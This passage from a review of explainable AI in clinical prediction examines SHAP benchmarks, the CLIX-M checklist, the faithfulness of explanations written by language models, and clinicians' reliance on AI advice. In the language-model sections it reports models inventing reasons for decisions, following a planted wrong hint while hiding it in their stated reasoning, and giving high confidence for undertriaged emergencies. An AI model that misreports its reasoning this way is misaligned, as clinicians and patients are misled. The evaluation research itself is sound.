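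A hospital could hide administrative factors and show the highest-ranked vital sign instead. This would change the top factor for 37% of patients, and the overall match rate for the boosted trees could then be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The new rate would be easy to check on the same data, and checking it would be more useful than removing those patients from the count.

### What a match means

The paper calls the recorded triggers "true causes", but a trigger is only the measurement that crossed a threshold. Suppose a ward patient is bleeding internally, and her pulse climbs for several hours before a drop in her blood pressure sets off the alarm. A model could correctly predict the alarm from her pulse. A faithful explanation would then put pulse first and count as a miss, while an unfaithful one that listed blood pressure would count as a match. Neither explanation would identify the bleeding.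 The match rate therefore measures how well an explanation anticipates the type of alarm, which is useful but different from faithfulness.

The match rate also needs a baseline. If low oxygen saturation set off 60% of the red flags, a chart that put oxygen saturation first for every patient would match 60% of the time and score higher than the boosted trees. Brankovic and colleagues compare the methods with one another but not with a fixed guess like this.

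Scoring only correct predictions also makes the explanations look better than they are. Suppose 40 of every 100 alerts are followed by a red flag. If the top factor matches the trigger in 48% of those 40, about 19 of the 100 alerts come with the right top factor. The 60 false alerts also have explanations, but there is no trigger for them to match, and the nurse can't tell in advance which alerts are false.

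### How far the methods agreed

For individual ward patients, the methods agreed on the top factor 84% of the time. They agreed on the top two, in any order, 20% of the time, and on the top three less than 3% of the time. For readmission, agreement was 55% on the top factor and under 1% on the top two.

The 84% figure is doubtful. It counts only exact matches of name, but agreement fell to 82% when the researchers counted any two factors derived from the same vital sign as a match. Two factors with the same name always come from the same measurement, so the looser test can't produce less agreement on the same patients. Either one figure is a reporting error or the two counts cover different patients.

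The 84% agreement also doesn't fit with the trigger results. When two explanations have the same top factor, they either both match the trigger or both miss it. Methods that agree on 84% of patients can therefore differ by at most 16 percentage points in their match rates, but the reported rates of 48% and 73% differ by 25. The researchers may have scored each model on its own correct predictions, which would be different sets of patients. Without knowing whether they did, it's hard to accept the paper's view that the high agreement is a reason for trust.

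The methods rarely agreed beyond the first factor when explaining individual patients, and a nurse sees explanations for one patient at a time. This low agreement on the top three is easy to miss in the lists for the whole ward population. In the first run, SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition gave the same five factors for the neural network, in a different order, and SHAP for the boosted trees shared four of them. A developer who looked only at these lists would conclude that the methods mostly agree.

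The signs were steadier, at least for the leading factor. The table shows average sign agreement across the five runs for SHAP on the trees and the network.

| | Leading factor | Top five factors | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Readmission | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The low figures for all inputs probably matter least, since many inputs contribute almost nothing and a tiny change can flip their sign. The top-five figure for readmission is more concerning, because about one bar in a five-bar chart would change place or direction.

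Rankings across the whole population changed little when the researchers retrained a model and explained it with SHAP. Deep Taylor Decomposition had the highest match rate with the triggers but was the least consistent. A hospital would therefore choose a different method depending on which criterion it used, and Tonekaboni and colleagues did not specify which should take priority.

The researchers became more pessimistic between the 2023 and journal versions of their study. In 2023 they described the explanations as "potentially reliable and actionable", but concluded that clinicians shouldn't yet use them to choose an intervention. The journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), reports that the explanations violated the consistency criterion and matched the triggers only moderately, at rates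 from 0.47 to 0.8. It concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide interventions but may offer useful insights and help developers find faults in a model. The later conclusion seems to fit the evidence better, though the evidence comes from a single dataset with recorded triggers. The researchers also discussed the clinical implications of the 2023 results with only one clinical specialist, and another might have judged the same lists differently.

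### Can an explanation that is right half the time still help?

Brankovic and colleagues argue that even an explanation that is right only half the time can help a clinician who knows little about the patient, because it adds some information. Whether that is true depends on what the clinician would have guessed without it.

Suppose red flags have three possible triggers, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and pulse, and the nurse wants to check the right one first. If all three are equally common, she'll be right 33 times in 100 by guessing and 50 times by following the explanation. Now suppose oxygen saturation triggers 60 red flags in 100 and the others trigger 20 each. The explanation is still right half the time for each trigger, with its errors split evenly between the other two. Among those 100 red flags, when the explanation lists blood pressure, the trigger is blood pressure in 10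 cases and oxygen saturation in 15. The nurse should check oxygen saturation first whatever the explanation lists, so the decision-value calculation gives the explanation a value of zero. If she follows it anyway, she'll be right 50 times in 100, compared with 60 if she always checks oxygen saturation first.

A nurse who has never met the patient still knows which alarms are common on her ward, so knowing little about the patient is not enough.

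A wrong suggestion wastes little of the clinician's time at the bedside, but a correct one also saves little, because she can quickly measure every vital sign. The researchers also suggest that explanations could help identify patients who look stable but are not, though the alert alone would provide most of that help.

The group's later interviews give a reason for more caution. Rahman and colleagues based their scenarios on the same deterioration work, and one junior doctor warned that such tools become "bargaining chips" when a clinical team disagrees, because people trust data in black and white over someone's gut feeling. If that's right, a team could accept a wrong factor on a screen over a colleague's correct hunch. The 2023 paper recommends that a clinician who already recognises what is happening treat a conflicting explanation like an alternative diagnosis. That is sensible, but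 considering one takes time, and about half of the suggestions would be wrong.

### The CLIX-M checklist

The group next set out what anyone evaluating clinical explanations should report. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) drew on their interviews with clinicians and on earlier research, including the three criteria, to write the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. The first of its 14 items covers the purpose of the explanations, and the rest cover clinical, decision and model attributes.

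Three clinical items have four-point scales. Domain relevance runs from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant", coherence from "very incoherent" to "very coherent", and actionability from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". The scales have no neutral midpoint, so raters have to lean toward one end. According to the checklist, the three ratings should not be added together, since they measure different things.

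Separate items cover properties that clinicians can't judge by reading an explanation:

- Correctness is the share of explanations that match a known answer, where one exists, as in the comparison with red-flag triggers.
- Confidence is how certain the explanation itself is. Developers can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the data or retraining the model and recording how much the factors move.
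- Causal validity is whether the method can capture causes. The checklist warns that SHAP and similar methods show correlations.

This separation is the main improvement on the original criteria. A single quality score would hide conflicts like the one in one of the checklist's examples, where explanations agree with the known answer only 40% of the time but an expert considers the main factors clinically relevant.

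The checklist also covers some of what the 2023 study left out. Under its troubleshooting item, researchers are meant to compare the main factors in correct and incorrect predictions, including false alarms. The checklist's advice on length of stay is to keep it in the model but leave it off the main display, or show it only as optional context.

The consistency item is narrower than the original criterion. It covers whether explanations stay the same under design changes and whether different models agree, but not whether explanations change when the prediction does, so a chart that showed the same two bars for every patient would score very well. Under domain relevance, the checklist's main table lists "explanation actionability" as the thing to assess, which looks like a drafting slip and confuses two items that the scales keep separate.

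Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional. They plan a Delphi process, in which a wider panel of experts works towards agreement over several rounds, and expect trials at several institutions later. The EQUATOR Network lists the checklist in its library of reporting guidelines for health research as *Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025). The listing makes it easier to find but isn't evidence that the scales work. According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, a 2026 article, no validated instrument yet captures both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance.

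### Measuring or declaring compliance

Two papers from 2026 show how differently researchers can use the checklist. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps doctors tell apart rare nerve and muscle diseases that look alike. It writes a summary and links claims to published papers. The researchers marked 12 of the checklist's 14 items as fully addressed. They marked the other two, causal validity and fairness, as partial and explained what was missing.

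Some of the 12 rest on real measurements, while others rest on figures that measure something else.

| Item | Evidence offered | Does it measure the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | Three neurologists' blinded ratings, from 1 to 5 | Yes |
| Correctness | A check of 200 claims against the abstracts they cite | Yes, with reservations |
| Domain relevance | The same actionability ratings | No |
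| Confidence | Confidence intervals for the study's averages, and a fixed confidence value for each grade of evidence | Partly |
| Consistency | A setting that reduces randomness in the model's output, and agreement between raters | No |

Two senior neurologists rated the system's actionability 0.85 and 0.80 points higher than that of a language model working without it. A trainee's ratings differed by only 0.27, which could easily be chance. The correctness check is weaker than it first appears. The checklist entry reports that 99% of claims were not contradicted by the cited abstract, but the abstract directly supported only 53% of them. The language model that wrote the summaries also did the checking.

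The consistency entry measures how closely two neurologists agreed about a summary, not whether the system would produce the same summary if it ran again. Running each case several times and comparing the results would have tested that. The domain relevance entry also doesn't measure its criterion, though the researchers can fairly blame the checklist's wording.

In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues (2026) come closer to merely declaring compliance. They used records of 1,415 emergency visits to eleven Spanish hospitals to predict whether a patient with diabetes had low or high blood sugar. They state that their models adhere to the CLIX-M standards and satisfy the CLIX-M "principle of simulatability", which is not one of its 14 items. They also say that practising clinicians confirmed the explanations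 in a structured review, but they give neither the number of clinicians nor their ratings. On stability, they report that the patterns held across different splits of the data, but they give no figure for how closely.

The researchers' other support for the explanations is published research, but that test would be hard to fail. The models linked higher white blood cell counts to low blood sugar. The cited studies connect high counts with the body's response to low blood sugar, but also with diabetic crises in which blood sugar is high, so the researchers could have called either direction plausible.

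A basic accuracy check would have revealed more about the models. The best accuracy was 74%, but 897 of the 1,215 patients (74%) had low blood sugar, so predicting low blood sugar for everyone would have been just as accurate. With only five inputs, the best accuracy was 70%, again the same as making one prediction for everyone. Some models identified a minority of the patients with high blood sugar, but a finger-prick test would measure any patient's blood sugar in under a minute. CLIX-M has no item for predictive accuracy, which other reporting guidelines cover, so researchers can complete all 14 items for a model that is no more accurate than predicting the same result for every patient.

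## Do the criteria work for explanations written by language models?

A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. It can explain a prediction in two ways. In one, a separate model makes the prediction, SHAP or a similar method computes the attributions, and the language model turns them into sentences. In the other, the language model takes the triage note as input and generates both a recommended level of urgency and the reasons for it.

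For the man at triage, both could produce the same sentence: "High risk, mainly because of his heart rate of 112 and his age." If the sentence restates the bar chart, it is faithful when it matches the chart and the chart matches the triage model. Anyone can check the first match by comparing the sentence with the chart. If the sentence gives the language model's own reason, there is no chart to compare it with. It is then faithful if his heart rate and age really affected the recommendation, which can be tested by changing them and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

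### Turning a chart into sentences

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a way to automate the comparison with the chart. A language model reads the prose and extracts each factor's rank, its sign and the patient's value. The system then compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches. "His pulse of 121" would be a value error, and "his age lowered the risk" would be a sign error.

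Sign errors are probably the most dangerous, and small models make many of them. In the audit reported in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), every model stated at least 90% of the values correctly, but the two smallest got the sign right only 71–76% of the time. At that rate, a paragraph that mentions four factors gives the wrong direction of effect on risk for about one of them.

Some errors arose because the model's priors about which factors should matter overrode the attributions. In one comparison, the model identified the top factor correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men, because women's top factor matched those priors less often. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an adverse decision, the model sometimes invented a reason. The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed none of the gaps between social groups.

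This kind of error would make it harder for the nurse to notice a problem with the triage model. Suppose the triage model relied mostly on registration desk 2, and the chart correctly listed the desk first. A language model biased toward clinical reasons might put the patient's pulse first instead. The nurse would then not see the desk at the top, an oddity that would have given her a reason to look more closely.

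### Why fluent prose does well on the first two criteria

Prose usually looks like a good fit for the task. In *NEURON*, narratives written from SHAP values scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgment, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone. The narratives also covered factors that made up 94% of the total attribution, which is a good result, but coverage alone wouldn't show whether a narrative gave a factor's effect the wrong sign.

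Prose can read well and still describe the wrong factors if it isn't closely tied to the attributions. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared a language model's explanations with SHAP for 14 intensive care patients. The explanations scored 0.67 for plausibility but only 0.17 for agreement with SHAP, and in half the cases the two shared no factors. Yet 93% of the explanations matched the direction of the predicted risk, so a clinician reading them would have had little reason to suspect a mismatch. The sample is tiny, however, and SHAP is an imperfect standard.

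A language model will also give the certainty rating that the Toronto clinicians asked for, whether or not the rating is informative. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings. Of these, 95.6% were high, including all 23 for emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent than they were.

A language model can just as easily end its explanation with next steps, such as "repeat the vital signs, record an electrocardiogram and look for infection", which are sensible for almost any 71-year-old with an unexplained fast pulse. By the decision-value calculation, advice that is the same for every such patient adds nothing to a department's usual routine. Satisfaction ratings may not reveal this. Research cited in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found that people were equally satisfied with actionable explanations and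 placebo explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content.

### A consistency test for a triage note

Consistency is harder to fake, but testing it is more difficult for written explanations than for a bar chart. The wording of the input, the order of its facts and random sampling (most language models choose each word partly by chance) can all change the output. The following test separates these influences.

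1. Write the man's triage note, including an oxygen saturation of 97%. Run it 20 times in separate sessions, and record the triage level and the stated reasons each time.
2. Change one clinically irrelevant detail, such as adding typing errors, making the tone more anxious or moving the vital signs to the end. Run each version 20 times.
3. Go back to the original note, lower the oxygen saturation to 88%, and run that version 20 times.
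4. Compare both the levels and the reasons across versions.
5. Take a fact that the reasons mention, remove it or make it normal, and see whether the level changes.

Before step 2 is run, a clinician who hasn't seen any outputs should confirm that the rewritten notes are equally urgent. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a physician check 60 rewrites that were supposed to keep every fact. Eight changed the urgency or content, for example by softening a warning sign. People can also disagree about which details are irrelevant. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added 32 supposedly non-clinical details to emergency records and found that many shifted GPT-4o-mini's triage scores. But the details included a recent hospital discharge,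 which a triage nurse might reasonably want to know about.

The repeated runs are needed because the model can give different outputs for the same note. Suppose it rates the original note "urgent" in 18 of 20 runs and the version with typing errors "urgent" in 17 of 20. If a developer ran each version once, the two ratings would differ 22% of the time. But two runs of the original note would also differ 18% of the time, so the typing errors had little or no effect.

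Current models vary in this way. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots the same 150 respiratory questions twice in July 2026. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The rounds were several days apart, so unannounced updates may explain some of the differences.

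The table shows how to read the results once the changes are larger than the variation between repeats.

| Change to the note | Triage level | Stated reasons | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Same | Same | Consistent, although a model that ignored the note would also do this |
| Irrelevant | Same | Different | The advice is stable, but the choice of reasons depends partly on wording |
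| Irrelevant | Different | Same | The reasons leave out whatever changed the advice |
| Irrelevant | Different | Different | The advice is unreliable, and new clinical reasons may be a rationalisation |
| Relevant | Different | Now mention oxygen | The expected result |
| Relevant | Different | Same | The reasons leave out the cause of the change |
| Relevant | Same | Now mention oxygen | Oxygen may have had no effect, or too little to change the level |
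| Relevant | Same | Same | The model may have ignored an important sign |

The most informative rows are those where the advice changes but the reasons don't. Suppose the model puts the man in the urgent group only when he sounds anxious, but gives "fast pulse and older age" as its reasons both times. Both facts are true in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. They may have contributed to the recommendation, but the explanation leaves out his tone. The nurse sees only one version, so she can't detect the omission.

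### What happens when the text changes

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the largest of these experiments on triage decisions, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 6,232 scenarios by changing the patient's gender or tone in patient questions and written cases. Five somewhat older models, from 2024 and the first half of 2025, decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios. On the original text, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Making the patient's language more colourful reduced its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

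Some rewrites may have changed the clinical picture, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3, but it was the least accurate model to begin with. Physicians gained 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence that they are steadier than the models, because the researchers kept only the cases on which physicians were steady.

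The order and form of the facts matter for newer models too. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on emergency cases presented first as a completed record and then as a conversation between nurse and patient. They measured agreement with the correct triage level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With the full record, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59. Every model did worse with conversations, even after it had the whole exchange.

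On 50 of the conversations, models and clinicians could choose when to commit to a level. The best model scored 0.295, while three emergency clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the conversations contained enough information for a good decision. Language models wrote most of the conversations, though, and real patients may be harder for both models and clinicians to assess.

Srirag and colleagues also found that removing the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the models' performance at every later stage of the conversation, while removing later exchanges made almost no difference. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could identify warning signs in those later exchanges when asked. This is a problem when a model explains its triage decision, because it could correctly mention a worrying symptom from the tenth exchange even though the first four had already settled the triage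 level.

Even the answer format can change what a model recommends. In one asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs with the letters and in all 25 without them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in every run in both formats. But across 60 cases and six models, removing the answer instructions barely changed average accuracy (81.4% with them and 80.6% without). Developers should report changes case by case, because a large change in one case can disappear in an average.

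Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote that asthma case themselves, but they chose the diagnosis because it had accounted for most of the missed emergencies in an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that earlier test, which collected 960 responses to 60 written cases. In borderline cases, the triage level shifted 13.3% of the time when a comment from family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without the comment. Nearly all the shifted answers were still clinically acceptable. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

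In the asthma emergencies, the stated reasons were more revealing. One response called a raised carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but then argued that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure, and recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. The explanation included the right fact but gave it too little weight. A nurse could spot this error from the text, but a patient at home might not.

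Researchers have paid less attention to whether the advice changes when it should. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) removed vital signs from children's emergency notes. The error rate of a specially trained Qwen2.5-7B model, measured against the recorded triage levels, rose only from 25.9% to 29.8%. The paper treats this as robustness to incomplete notes, which is an advantage in a busy department. But it may also mean that vital signs had little influence on the model, in which case an explanation that cited a child's oxygen saturation would need checking.

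### Do the stated reasons drive the answer?

The triage experiments mostly scored the advice. The best evidence from systematic tests of the reasons comes from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 of these questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

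That doesn't mean 90% of the reasons were false. A good doctor who sees a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure might still suspect sepsis if any one of them were missing. Removing a single fact shows whether it was necessary, but a fact can influence a decision without being necessary, so Afolabi and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on causal influence.

They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as a sign of rationalisation. But only 8 to 14 of the 100 answers were wrong to begin with, depending on the model. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the removals, so overall they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

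Their experiment with hints is more convincing, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line saying that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. A hint this blunt is unlikely in a hospital, but a referral letter with the words "probably viral" could have a similar effect.

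In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar removal test on 150 MedQA questions with six mostly smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. This rate was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones, and it was lower when a model gave the same answer on repeated runs. They conclude that a model's answers can be consistent even when its stated reasons are unfaithful.

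Random variation is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. If a model's answer varies from run to run, it will sometimes change by chance after a concept is removed, and the score counts that change as evidence that the concept mattered. Hard questions produce both more wrong answers and more variation. The paper's worked example looks suspicious because it counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cause of the answer, but the diagnosis doesn't appear in the case as printed, so there was apparently nothing to remove. Repeating each version, as in the triage test, would show how many changes were due to chance.

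In the same experiment, the concepts a model cited overlapped by only 3% to 13% between runs, depending on the model. Wording may explain some of the low overlap, since "low oxygen" and "hypoxia" could count as different concepts. The full reasoning texts were much more alike. Even so, a clinician who reads one list of key factors shouldn't assume that a second run would produce the same list.

A better measure would compare how much each fact changes the answer with how often the explanations mention it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this with 50 responses per question, which averages out much of the random variation. In one MedQA case, a patient's mental status on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answers, but only about 10% of its explanations mentioned it. The method gave GPT-3.5 a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.77. The range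 is wide because the test used only 30 questions.

Clinicians can't replace such tests by grading the explanations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct even if it didn't cause the answer.

### What do clinicians ask these systems to do?

In at least one large deployment, most requests were for help with the patient's record. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe Scout, an assistant built into the records system at Duke University's hospitals. Over 11 months, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks. Of these, 40% were to summarize, 16% to find specific information, 16% to draft text, 15% to evaluate or calculate something, and 11% to extract data into a structured form.

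Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, so these figures can't show how much clinicians would want such advice if Scout offered it. An assistant at a Brussels hospital did offer it. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that 11% of the assistant's 14,910 conversations were requests for decision support.

For this kind of work, the most useful explanation is often a citation. Scout links each claim to the note or measurement it came from, so a clinician can open the source with a click. A citation is then faithful if the source supports the claim, which is much easier to check than whether a stated reason drove a recommendation. In an earlier trial, a manual review of 187 claims found no fabricated content.

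Citations still don't reveal every error. Clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that the model sometimes misread dose descriptions and added the doses up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke's team caught it before clinical use and instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose.

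Citations also don't reveal omissions. In the Brussels pilot, omission was the most common reason physicians selected when they marked an answer down. To find omissions, someone has to read the record independently or run the request again and compare the answers. Duke requires automated fact-checking and consistency checks across cases for saved prompts approved for use throughout the health system. By August 2026, two of the 752 saved prompts had reached that stage.

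## Do explanations help clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice?

A useful explanation should make the triage nurse more willing to follow the model when it is right and less willing when it is wrong. The experiment that added a clinical interpretation to SHAP charts showed that an explanation can increase reliance on advice, but it did not show whether that reliance was warranted.

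The explanation's effect is also easy to confuse with the prediction's. Suppose nurses judge 70 of 100 patients correctly on their own, 76 with the model's score, and 77 with the score and a chart explaining it. The prediction added six correct judgments and the explanation added one. Reporting a gain of seven "with explainable AI" wrongly attributes all seven to the chart. Even the net gain of one might combine four more correct judgments when the score was right with three fewer when it was wrong.

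### When the advice is wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice to test whether explanations limit the harm from model errors. Regulators had recently called for explanations for this purpose. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part in a survey with nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

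The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the percentage-point change in their accuracy from that baseline.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation | Added by the explanation |
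|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.3 |

(The last figure is the published one, which differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

The prediction alone accounted for 2.9 points of the 4.4-point gain. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains without and with the explanation (0.5 to 5.2 and 2.0 to 6.9) overlap so much that the explanation's 1.5 points may well be chance. With the biased model, the interval for the explanation's effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations could have made accuracy slightly worse or undone nearly two thirds of the harm. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than that interval supports. Even at the top of the interval, though, clinicians would be about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

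Small effects could still matter to a hospital. If the averages are accurate, a tool without explanations does more harm than good once more than about 20% of its predictions are biased (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). With explanations, the threshold is about 33% (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 0.33). The data are too imprecise to confirm that difference or rule it out.

Wrong predictions can do much more damage than this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI and no explanations. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,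 the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A newer mammography experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, gives the best evidence that explanations can make clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations once unaided, once with AI recommendations, and once with recommendations plus heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but believable. When the AI's advice came before the radiologists' own decision, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When it came afterwards, they changed a correct first reading to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

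The true effect may be smaller. The phase with heatmaps always came last, so readers had already seen every case twice. The raw counts for advice shown first imply a 62% reduction in the odds of following wrong advice, but the researchers' adjusted model gives 44%. The errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones, because the researchers altered the recommendation and not the model, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original output. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap reflects the same mistake and may look convincing.

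### When clinicians turn down right advice

Clinicians lose accuracy when they ignore good AI advice, although most worries about medical AI are about overreliance. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 brain scans. Everyone read every scan in three separate sessions: with no AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The order was random, which avoids the main problem with the Milan experiment.

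*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026, in which readers took part between February and August 2023. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If 80% of readers would diagnose a scan correctly unaided, this would raise the share to about 88%. The advice didn't make readers significantly faster.

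That comparison includes the effect of the prediction as well as the annotations. Gaube and colleagues report that the annotations themselves reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on the harder scans that did show a bleed. This is encouraging, because readers who wrongly dismiss a correct warning about a subtle bleed may only need to be shown where it is.

The finding that under-reliance did more harm than overreliance partly reflects the mix of advice. Of the 50 scans, 40 came with right advice and 10 with wrong advice. Suppose a reader rejects right advice 10% of the time and follows wrong advice 30% of the time. She makes four errors from under-reliance and three from overreliance, even though she is three times as likely to err when the advice is wrong. If the model were right 95% of the time, under-reliance would cause more than six times as many of her errors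 as overreliance. So as models improve, hospitals can expect a larger share of the remaining errors to come from ignoring good advice, even if clinicians behave as before. The errors also differ in seriousness, since a missed bleed usually harms a patient more than a false alarm does.

Other recent work also finds that clinicians underuse AI advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) covers more than 300 medical professionals who made decisions in six diagnostic settings and then saw an AI's second opinion. Average accuracy rose by only 2 points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and clinicians more often failed to use the advice than misused it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and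 treated them as independent of their own judgments. If a radiologist and a model both respond to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

An explanation might help with the second mistake by showing the radiologist that the model is relying on the shadow she has already noticed. It is less clear whether it would help with the first. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, 51% said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them and 3% when it didn't. If they act on those views, the tool will almost never correct them. But their distrust may be reasonable, because only 18.5% thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

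### When nobody knows the right answer

For many treatment decisions, researchers can't say which advice was right. In sepsis, for example, experts disagree about the best doses of fluid and vasopressor. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how much advice changed what doctors prescribed. They gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or those doses along with the features that most influenced the AI's recommendation.

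Seeing the AI's doses clearly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but the explanation didn't detectably add to that influence. Compared with prescriptions by doctors who had no advice, fluid prescriptions shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the doses alone and 85 ml an hour when they also saw the explanation. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors took about 79 seconds per case without the explanation and 83 with it, so they probably didn't spend long studying it. Several said that the listed features were physiologically implausible.

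These results can't show whether any doctor was right to change a dose or wrong to ignore the explanation. The same group's next experiment came closer to showing this by including plainly dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and received invented AI recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

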